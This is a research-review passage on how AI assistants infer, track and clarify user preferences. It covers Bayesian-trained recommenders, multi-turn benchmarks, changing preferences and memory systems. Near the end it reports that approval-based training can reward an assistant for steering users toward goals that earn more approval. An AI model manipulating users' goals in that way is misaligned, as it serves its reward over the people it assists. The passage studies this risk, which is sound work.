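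A training experiment more clearly separates inferring a user's preferences from recommending flights that fit them. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's weights, without training it to recommend flights. Recommendations calculated from the model's estimates were right 79% of the time, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, but the model's direct recommendations were right only 55% of the time.

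### Training on educated guesses

The researchers' main remedy was to train models on examples of good recommendations. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 6,240 five-round conversations. One version of each model learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other learned to copy an *oracle*, which knew the user's weights and was always right.

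The training conversations were all about flights, but the researchers also tested the models on hotels and on shopping for real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. These are Gemma's accuracies after five rounds, in per cent:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
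| Shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same order on every task, although the difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant for Qwen on shopping. The transfer to shopping is useful because it is hard to list every possible shopper and apply Bayes' rule. The transfer was incomplete, though, because a copy of Gemma trained directly on shopping conversations reached 84%.

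The model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the oracle's correct answers. A plausible explanation is that the oracle's early answers depend on weights that the conversation has not yet revealed, so the model can't learn a rule for producing them. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on evidence that the model also has. Errors alone do not help. When the researchers made the oracle wrong at random 40% of the time, roughly as often as the Bayesian Assistant, the trained model reached only 45%.

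The guesses were useful even when they came from a poor starting assumption. One version of the Bayesian Assistant began with a prior opposite to Gemma's. For example, if Gemma's prior favored users who like cheap flights, the assistant's prior favored users who like expensive ones. Gemma still reached 66% after training on this version's recommendations.

### Do the trained models act on their beliefs?

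A model could learn to imitate the Bayesian Assistant without estimating the user's weights. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues checked the same trained models for such estimates in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They used *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. From the middle layers onward, the probes recovered much of what the Bayesian Assistant would believe about the user. They worked better on the copy of Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant than on the copy trained on the oracle, and recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

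They then fed these decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's own rule for choosing a flight, and measured how often the result matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation:

| Version of Gemma | Its own recommendations | Calculated from its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on the oracle | 69% | 78% |

The Bayesian-trained model scores only two points lower on its recommendations than on its beliefs, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from wrong beliefs. The oracle-trained model scores nine points lower, and its activations contain information about the user that its recommendations don't reflect.

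To test whether the models use the beliefs that can be decoded from them, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered those beliefs. They took the average activation pattern from conversations with, say, users who strongly prefer cheap flights, and mixed it into the model's activations. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have changed and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly in 77% of cases, with the two situations weighted equally, and the oracle-trained model in 52%, close to chance. When the oracle-trained model received the Bayesian-trained model's pattern instead of its own, its score rose to 61%, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference.

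This is good evidence that the Bayesian-trained model acts at least partly on an estimate of the user's preferences. The evidence that the oracle-trained model doesn't do so is weaker, because the researchers chose which layers and positions to alter to suit the Bayesian-trained model. The oracle-trained model may store or use such an estimate elsewhere. Linear probes can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

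### Finding out what the user has not said

In the flight task, the assistant can learn only from the flights the experimenter provides, but in an ordinary conversation it can also ask questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use questions to discover *latent preferences*. These are requirements that are part of the user's goal but missing from the request. For example, one user asks for restaurants in Mumbai without mentioning that they avoid spicy food.

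The benchmark has three tasks:

- In 20 Questions, the assistant has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object, such as an animal or a landmark.
- In personalised question answering, the user has one to three hidden preferences about a subject such as travel or personal finance, and the assistant can ask up to ten questions.
- In personalised summarisation, the user has hidden preferences about how to summarise a text, again with up to ten questions.

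GPT-4o played the user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. After each answer, the assistant produced a full reply, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether it met all the hidden preferences. The conversation ended with the first reply that did.

Tsaknakis and colleagues give the overall range of success rates as 32% to 98%, although they also report rates as low as 20% in some settings. Success depended heavily on the subject. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping. More preferences usually made the task harder. In 20 Questions, accuracy fell sharply if the assistant didn't know the object's category.

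The restaurant example shows how a model can waste its questions. GPT-4o-mini asked about favourite cuisines, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and learned about the spicy food on its third question. Qwen 2.5 7B asked about Indian food, the regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals before it reached dietary restrictions on its fifth question.

The most common errors came after the assistant had discovered the preference. Sometimes it neglected or contradicted the preference later in the conversation, and sometimes it applied the preference only partially in its final answer. In these cases the assistant failed to use information it already had, as Gemma did when it failed to pick the right flight from a description of the user.

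The success rates may also overstate how well the models discovered preferences. An assistant had up to ten attempts at a reply, and the judge stopped the test as soon as one succeeded, a signal that a real assistant doesn't get. A reply can also satisfy a preference that the assistant never discovered, if almost any sensible reply would do so. This may partly explain why medical questions were so much easier than shopping. The four models were small even for 2025, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

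### Requirements scattered over many turns

Even when users state what they want, they seldom put it all in one message. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured this in 8,133 real conversations, 670 of them commercial and 7,463 from PRISM, the study of people from many countries that also supplied test data for personalised reward models. Tannenbaum, who works at the AI-search company Aiso, searched the users' messages for nine kinds of information, including budget, location, intended use and corrections.

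In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, the user's earlier messages contained at least one kind of information missing from the final message. The figures rose to 72.2% and 71.0% in conversations with five or more user messages. The final message also added something new in nearly one conversation in five. Tannenbaum gives an invented example of a user who asks for a light laptop for travel, adds a $900 limit and a need for good Linux support, and ends with "Not that one. Which is better?", which is useless without the earlier messages.

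These figures come from word patterns, which don't show whether an earlier requirement still applied at the end of the conversation. Tannenbaum also did not test whether leaving out the history would change a model's answers. The study does establish that a reward model or benchmark that receives only the final message will often lack information the user has already given.

Models have trouble combining information given over several turns. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues compared models' performance when they received a whole instruction at once with their performance when they received the same content in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average with the pieces, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026). This kind of test doesn't require the assistant to infer an unstated goal, because the user eventually states everything.

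Ye and colleagues found that newer models still struggle with long conversations. They wrote 209 tasks in Chinese, each a conversation of 12 to 76 turns, based on the kinds of mistakes a large chatbot had made with real users. In one, the user mentions that the couch is covered in cat hair. More than 40 turns later, after discussing skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for flowers for the home. The assistant should leave out lilies, which are toxic to cats. Other tasks test whether the model applies revised instructions or works out what "it" refers to when the thing was mentioned much earlier.

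GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. This standard is demanding because the tasks have about 30 scored items on average. A model with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 30 items would meet all of them only 40% of the time. Ye and colleagues also selected the tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for their difficulty, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 fails in most ordinary conversations. It does show that a model can get most details right and still give an unusable answer because it missed one. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

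### When history gets in the way

Earlier turns can also mislead a model. Sun, Gu and colleagues tested this in *When History Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) with 7,000 tasks about video and audio clips. In some tasks, the user asks a question about one clip, then shows another and wants the same question answered about it. The model needs the earlier question but must not simply repeat the earlier answer. In other tasks, the user shows a new clip but asks about an old one.

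When the model received the right question and clip together in a single message, the median accuracy across 13 models was 93.7%. It fell to 72.3% when the model had to get one of them from the conversation. The drop depended on whether the rest of the conversation pointed to the same answer. These are the median accuracies in conversations with five user turns:

| What the model has to do | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
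|---|---|---|
| Apply an earlier question to a new clip | 79.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer a new question about an earlier clip | 78.9% | 19.9% |

Conflict means that the earlier clip gave a different answer to the same question (first row) or that the new clip suggests a plausible wrong answer (second row). A test in which old and new information agree can therefore make a model look much better at using history than it is.

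Forgetting the question was not the main problem for some models. In a separate check, Qwen3-Omni could repeat the earlier question in 96.8% of the tasks where the old and new clips gave different answers, but it answered only 81.8% correctly. When Sun and colleagues restated the question in the final message, its accuracy rose to 95.2%. Removing the outdated answer from the history helped less and slightly lowered accuracy for two of three models. Training Qwen3-Omni on conversations of this kind raised its overall accuracy by only 3.4 points.

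Restating helps because it puts the relevant information next to the request. The contract assistant could similarly write down the goal it has inferred ("You plan to negotiate, and the deadline is Friday") before it drafts the letter. This would also let the user correct a mistake, but it can't help if the inferred goal is wrong and the user doesn't notice.

### Simulated users and real people

The flight experiments and the latent preference benchmark mostly use simulated users who each have one fixed goal and answer consistently with it.

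Qiu and colleagues compared their simulated users with 500 real people. Each participant rated how much they cared about each feature of a flight, then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. Although they were instructed to follow their stated preferences, their choices matched those preferences only about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

This is a serious problem for the Bayesian Assistant, which permanently rules out any preferences that would have led to a different choice. If each choice independently had a 60% chance of matching a person's stated preferences, all five would match for only 8% of people, and the program would wrongly rule out everyone else's stated preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that its accuracy with simulated users fell from 81% to 68% when one of their choices was random, and to 42% when three were.

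The models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant were more robust than the program itself. They did better with the real participants, and Gemma also did better with simulated users who chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time. The trained models only approximate the program's rule, which may make them less likely to rule out a goal because of one odd choice.

Untrained models also did surprisingly well with real people, although they did not improve from round to round. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a model could do well by always favoring them. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the simulated users to preferences that participants had actually stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. The original test made every combination of preferences equally common, so it exaggerated how badly an untrained assistant would serve typical customers, and probably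 also how much they would gain from the training. However, good average accuracy can hide poor service to unusual users. Gemma was less accurate the further a user's preferences were from its prior expectations, and inference from the conversation matters most for these users.

The 60% figure could reflect either mistakes in people's choices or goals that the questionnaire failed to capture. For example, someone may care about price only above $500, or accept a stop only on a long journey, and four ratings on a five-point scale can't express either preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it's impossible to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

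The same model can look mediocre or excellent at discovering preferences, depending on how forthcoming the experimenter makes the simulated user. Tsaknakis and colleagues repeated part of their summarisation test with a more active user, who saw a draft summary after each turn and could either answer the assistant's question or say what to change. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%, and GPT-4o-mini went from 64% to 100% on patent documents. Tsaknakis and colleagues think the original, passive user is more realistic, because few people comment so helpfully on every draft.

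Tannenbaum's data suggest that real users fall in between. About one follow-up message in five added a kind of information the user hadn't mentioned before. It's unclear from the transcripts whether users had these requirements in mind from the start or thought of them only after reading the assistant's reply. A simulated user with a fixed list of preferences can reproduce only the first case.

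## What happens when the goal changes or was never settled?

Most of the results so far assume the user has one goal throughout. Suppose instead that a user who was deciding whether to sign the contract (goal A) begins preparing to negotiate (goal B). Their earlier reactions are still good evidence of what they wanted then, but the assistant has to write for what they want now. Other users may have no settled goal, so there may be nothing for their reactions to reveal.

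### Letting old evidence fade

An assistant that assumes a fixed goal is slow to notice a change because it keeps counting the evidence for the old goal. After ten approvals of signing replies, for example, the assistant puts the odds of A at about 59,000 to 1, and it then needs six disapprovals in a row before it favours B.

An assistant that allows for change adjusts its beliefs before it uses each new reaction. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give the general rule. If zₜ is the user's state at time t and oₜ is what the assistant observes, then

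P(zₜ | o₁ … oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | zₜ) Σ P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) P(zₜ₋₁ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the user's possible earlier states. With two goals and a probability h of switching between turns, the sum for A is (1 − h) × P(A) + h × P(B). If h is 5%, the odds before each new reaction can never exceed 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Ten approvals then bring the odds of A to only 38 to 1, and two disapprovals are enough to favour B.

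*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the same pattern for an ideal decision maker. Old evidence gradually loses influence while beliefs are weak, and strong beliefs level off. People in two experiments made decisions consistent with this rule.

The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes abandon the right goal. A user who still has goal A disapproves of one signing reply in ten, so the chance of two disapprovals in a row is 1%, and the chance of six in a row is one in a million. The best value of h depends on how often users change their goals. If h were 50%, the assistant would ignore everything before the latest reaction.

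### One history, several sequences of goals

Suppose the user approves of three signing replies and then four summaries, but disapproves of the next three signing replies. The user probably had goal A for the first three turns and goal B for the last three. The reactions to the summaries are equally likely under both goals, so the user could have had either goal on each of those four turns. Therefore, 2⁴ = 16 sequences of goals fit the history equally well.

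*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards vary over time, this ambiguity can arise at every step. One of its remedies is to prefer the explanation with the fewest switches. In the example, this leaves five sequences, each with a single switch at a different time. The timing can matter because, if the user said during the summaries that the fee must stay as it is, the assistant can't tell whether this was a condition for signing or an opening position for the negotiation. Preferring few switches is also only an assumption, and it will make a user who wavers look more decided than they are.

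### Six months with a simulated user

In real conversations, nobody records when a user's preferences changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses simulated users. A program first sets what a user prefers and when that changes, and language models then write conversations to match, so the researchers know the intended answer to every question.

The benchmark has 360 simulated users. Each user's conversations span six months and average about 4,300 turns in total. Occasionally, a life event changes two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, but may express them in later conversations.

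One of these users runs a traditional restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes to be supported with stories. A fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award then change her preferences. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate in December, the right reply is a three-step plan rather than another story, which would fit her outdated preference.

Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies that differ in the preference they serve. About 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, and in these, one wrong reply usually serves the old preference. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the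 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Every model exceeded 25%, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin.

These models may have missed the relevant remarks because the history was very long. To check, Li and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them only the relevant conversations. These were the ones that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. In a third version, the user added one sentence stating the change.

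| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Supplying only the relevant conversations cut the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300, but neither model did better, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon, which suggests that both models often failed to infer the new preference from the event.

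The evidence is stronger for Astra than for Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference raised Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points, while an irrelevant remark about clearing out an email inbox made almost no difference. For Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant remark 4.6, and neither gain was clearly different from zero.

Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time even when the change was stated explicitly. Some of these errors may have occurred because the replies didn't clearly serve the intended preference. When the two models read one reply at a time and had to name the preference it served, they gave the intended answer for only about 82% of replies. Astra may also be bad at matching a reply to a known preference, as Gemma was with flights.

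### How much do the scores depend on the design?

Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all got it wrong without the full history. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the wording of the replies, but it makes the remaining ones unusually hard. Five models guessing independently would all miss a question 33% of the time (0.8⁵), yet only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidate questions passed. Most candidates must therefore have contained clues to the right answer, and many of those that passed probably contain clues to a wrong one. This would explain how a model can do worse than chance. When only three of the five models had to be wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.

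The filter makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, so comparisons within the benchmark are more useful. The 25 models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, which suggests that change explains only a small part of the difficulty. Whether models choose the outdated reply more often than other wrong replies also depends on which language model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors in histories written by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% in those written by the other two models, about the share expected if errors were spread evenly.

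People can't always tell the new preference from the event either. Three annotators read what the user said about the event, along with the user's profile and old preference, and chose the new preference from five possibilities. Their majority matched the intended answer on 86.7% of 60 items, and all three matched it on 70%. On the items all three got right, the 25 models were right only 29.9% of the time, so ambiguous events don't explain most of the models' errors. The annotators had an easier task, though, because they saw the relevant conversation and chose between named preferences instead of replies.

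### How often do people's preferences change?

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. At each of seven surveys, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this definition, 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were under way changed preferences.

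The figure depends heavily on how large a move counts. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four. Some ratings may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the event. The calculation left out cancelled and delayed events, which could have shown how often ratings move that far without the event. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40, so the rate may differ for other people.

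If the figure is roughly right, most events barely change people's preferences. An assistant that hears about a promotion or a house move should then usually keep its beliefs about the user's preferences, unless the event obviously affects them. This default is reasonable with real users but would do badly on the benchmark, where most questions concern preferences that have changed.

### Search and memory

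Assistants often store past conversations and search them when a new request arrives. Li and colleagues tested four ways of replacing the full history with ten turns. One chose the most recent turns, and the other three chose the turns most similar to the question. All four lowered accuracy on changed preferences in all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method.

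Searching by similarity fails because a conversation about a diagnosis or a new job may share no words with a question about how the user likes to receive advice. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, fewer than the 22.1% expected from picking turns at random. Taking notes didn't help either. Astra and Argon were told to read the relevant conversations, note any changed preferences, and then answer from their notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, well below their scores when they answered directly from the conversations.

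A memory system can also find the new information and fail to act on it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers then ask three kinds of question:

- whether the user still cycles to work;
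- for a bicycle maintenance plan, on the grounds that the user rides every day;
- for a commuting plan for the week, with no mention of cycling or the injury.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly and adapted its plans 71% of the time. But it rejected a request based on the outdated fact only 30% of the time. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

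Five existing memory systems, all built on the older model GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. In the best of them, LightMem, the search returned the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions, but more than half of those answers were still wrong. The cause seems to be how the system stores information. When a new remark arrived, LightMem usually found the old entry it affected, but flagged only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the memory, with nothing to show which was current.

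Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that makes this decision as soon as the new remark arrives. It looks for old entries that the remark might directly or indirectly affect and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with false premises. On plans that didn't mention the change, CUPMEM succeeded only 32% to 43% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it.

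Marking an entry as outdated is also risky if the remark has another explanation. In one scenario, a user finds a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, which is taken to mean they have moved away from Portland, but they might be on holiday. The "unknown" mark is useful in such cases because it stops the assistant from relying on the old entry without making it assume a new one.

The memory system that Lu and colleagues built records the evidence for each belief, the situations in which it applies, and whether the user has since replaced or withdrawn it. The system can therefore apply an order for oat milk to one delivery without treating it as a standing preference. On a benchmark that includes changing preferences, this system scored 53.7% with one assistant, compared with 48.9% for the best of five other memory systems. Giving the assistant the full history worked better, at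 56.9%. The extra fields added only 1.3 points over a version with plain notes. Most of the improvement came from training the system to select what mattered for the current request.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run background processes that rewrite a user's stored memory to keep it current. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI reports that its system succeeds 75.1% of the time in its own test of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024.

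### Accepting or rejecting a change

Updating should be easier when the user says outright what has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* with 414 tasks in mathematics, code, databases and software tool use. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at \$1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost from details the user reveals over several turns. Partway through, the user may ask two clarifying questions about the number of bags, or suggest two bags instead of four and then accept or reject the idea. The right answer is \$150 if the user accepts the change and \$300 otherwise.

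The researchers also put each task into a single message, with and without the proposed change. The table shows average accuracy for eight models:

| What the user does | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task only | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Asks two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

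Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores far more than the change of mind did. But even a rejected change, which should make no difference, lowered scores by 8.1 points in multi-turn conversations and 7.5 points in single messages. Models scored 90.9% when a single message simply stated the revised task, so the accepted changes did not make the tasks themselves harder.

Many wrong answers included content that no longer applied. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved without the interruption but got wrong with it. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the wrong answers after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of those after an acceptance. These counts include mentions in explanations and code comments, so the model did not always use the content. Accuracy fell further when the user kept changing their mind. After four proposals, all rejected,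 it was 20.8 points lower than with no interruption, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of clarifying questions.

When the programming tasks were spread over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% whatever the user did. Both were less reliable on other tasks, scoring below 50% on databases and tool use in all four versions of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell from 88% to 58% when the user only asked clarifying questions, so some of the losses in this experiment did not come from failing to track a change.

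Training can reduce these losses. The researchers trained four models on full conversations, each to match the answer that a copy without this training gives when shown only the final version of the task. This raised average accuracy by 10.8 points, but on rejected changes the method did no better than ordinary training on correct answers.

In the experiment, only one requirement changes per task, and the user always announces the decision. It is harder for the assistant to tell whether the goal has changed when a user says "maybe we should negotiate" and never returns to the subject.

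### Ratings with no preference behind them

So far, every user has had a preference at each moment, even if it changed later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train assistants may not reflect a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers. A rating may have several sources:

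- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the question or the procedure, as when a rater misreads the task.
- A *genuine preference* exists before the question and stays fairly stable across wordings and occasions.

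A single rating can't show which of these it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same person again with one thing changed:

| Test | What changes | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Only the occasion | A non-attitude |
| Wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which response comes first | Careless answering or a habit of choosing by position |
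| Related questions | The question, but not the underlying value | No coherent position on that value |

They applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

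In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests are, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two requests that meant much the same thing. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

These results show that inconsistent ratings are common, but not how often each cause produces them. The 44 cases include only ratings that disagreed, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by judging whether the content could support a preference, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes.

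The inconsistencies can affect what a model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who gives nearly everything a high score will be consistent without thinking much. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting ratings by consistency produces better reward models.

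The tests have gaps too. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass them all, although they are answering different questions. The time test also can't distinguish a non-attitude from a change of mind when there are only two ratings. A longer series helps, because someone who changed their mind should rate consistently before the change and consistently after it, while someone with no opinion will go back and forth. Letting raters abstain would catch some non-attitudes directly.

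### What is there to identify?

If a user has no preference between signing and negotiating, an assistant that considers only goals A and B is looking for a preference that doesn't exist. It can add "no preference" as a third candidate, as Ghafouri and colleagues do in their formal model, so that it also checks whether the user has a preference at all.

Constructed preferences are harder because the user does come to want something, but what they want depends on the conversation. Suppose 70% of undecided users adopt whichever goal the first draft serves. Then 70% will want to sign if the assistant starts with an acceptance, and 70% will want to negotiate if it starts with a counter-offer. An assistant that always starts the same way would predict its own users well without having discovered a goal that existed before the draft.

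If the assistant varied the first draft at random, it could learn how a user's choices depend on which draft they see first. This is a fact about the user even if they have no settled goal, but it doesn't determine which draft the assistant should show first.

*DiscoverLLM* avoids the problem of unsettled goals by assuming that the user had the goal all along in a vague form. In its example, someone asks for an essay with a "unique tone", finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realises that they want something personal but restrained. In the paper's model, a draft can reveal only what the user was already disposed to want, and the user never abandons a wish once they have discovered it, so there is a right answer for the assistant to find. The paper acknowledges that real users may instead form their intentions entirely through the interaction, which gives the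 assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

An assistant's influence on a user's goals can distort training. Suppose users who adopt goal A approve 90% of later drafts, while those who adopt goal B approve 80%. Training that rewards approval will then favour first responses that lead users to adopt goal A, because those users approve more often. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence without anyone intending it. It compares eight ways of defining what an assistant should aim for when preferences can change, such as giving weight to what the user wanted earlier or will want later. All eight either risk encouraging influence that the user would not want or make the assistant too cautious to be much help.

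## When should an assistant ask, and what should it ask?

An assistant that can't tell from the history whether a user wants to sign the contract or negotiate can ask. It may learn more from one clear answer than from many reactions to drafts. But a question takes up the user's time, and it helps only if the answer changes what the assistant does next.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the two goals are equally likely and the user will need n drafts, such as letters, tailored to the goal. As before, users approve a draft with probability 0.9 if it fits their goal and 0.3 if it doesn't, so they approve a draft based on a guess with probability 0.6. A truthful answer that settles the goal raises this to 0.9 for every draft. Asking gains 0.3n approvals on average, so the assistant should ask if the burden on the user, measured in approvals, is smaller than that. The limit is 0.3 approvals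 for one draft and 1.5 for five.

Asking about the user's goal doesn't help while the same response would suit any of their likely goals, as when they only want a clause explained. It is usually best to wait until the user requests a draft, because they may have revealed their goal by then. An agent that will work unattended overnight is an exception, since it has to ask before the user leaves.

The question adds 0.3n only if the assistant learns nothing from reactions to its drafts. If it does learn, the chance of approval rises to 0.78 on the second draft and 0.82 on the third even without a question, so over three drafts the question adds about 0.50 instead of 0.90. If every user who gets the wrong draft explains what is wrong, the question prevents only the first mistake and adds 0.3 however long the conversation lasts.

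*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that uses simulation to compare how much it would gain by asking first with how much it would gain by acting and letting the user correct it. Acting is often better when the user can easily make corrections, but asking is worth more when the action is final, as when the assistant sends a letter itself.

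### Dividing the possibilities evenly

Most requests leave more than two possibilities open, and the assistant has to choose among many questions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose the question whose answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most. They suspected that language models are better at proposing solutions than at judging questions, so their method uses the first skill to support the second:

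1. The model generates a varied sample of solutions that meet every requirement the user has stated.
2. It generates several candidate questions.
3. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the one the user wanted.
4. The program asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.
5. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and the process starts again.

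An even division is best if all the solutions are equally likely. With N solutions, the uncertainty before the question is log₂ N bits. If a share pₐ of the solutions would lead to answer a, the uncertainty after that answer is log₂(N pₐ). The average reduction is

information gain = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A yes-or-no question that divides 20 solutions into two groups of 10 gains 1 bit, while one that divides them into 2 and 18 gains 0.47. A question with more possible answers can gain more, but the user may have to read a long list of options.

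In one test, the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. It then ranked ten guesses, scoring 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when it asked whatever question it thought best. GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.8 and 5.5. GPT-4o-mini also reached 6.6 by writing five questions and picking one itself, so the calculation helped the more capable model less. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities, instead of treating them as equally likely, lowered the scores to 4.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.0 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the models' probabilities were poor predictors of the hidden animal.

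In the other test, which used programming tasks, each question was a proposed test case, such as an input with its expected output, and the answer was whether the test case was correct. After four questions, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs passed the hidden tests on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 70.8% when the model chose its questions without the calculation. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that test cases can also help a model solve an unambiguous task, so the improvement from asking isn't all due to clearer goals. The answers came from running a correct program, which is more reliable than a person.

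### Dividing the decisions instead

The most informative question may have no effect on the assistant's reply. Suppose a user asks for a letter about the contract and has one of four equally likely goals:

| Goal | Is the contract for work? | Right draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it for themselves | No | Acceptance |
| Accept it for a relative | No | Acceptance |
| Accept it for their employer | Yes | Acceptance |
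| Negotiate for their employer | Yes | Counter-offer |

Asking "Is this for work?" splits the four goals two and two, which gains 1 bit. Asking "Do you want to change the terms?" splits them three and one, which gains only 0.81 bits, so the question about work is the better choice under the even-division rule.

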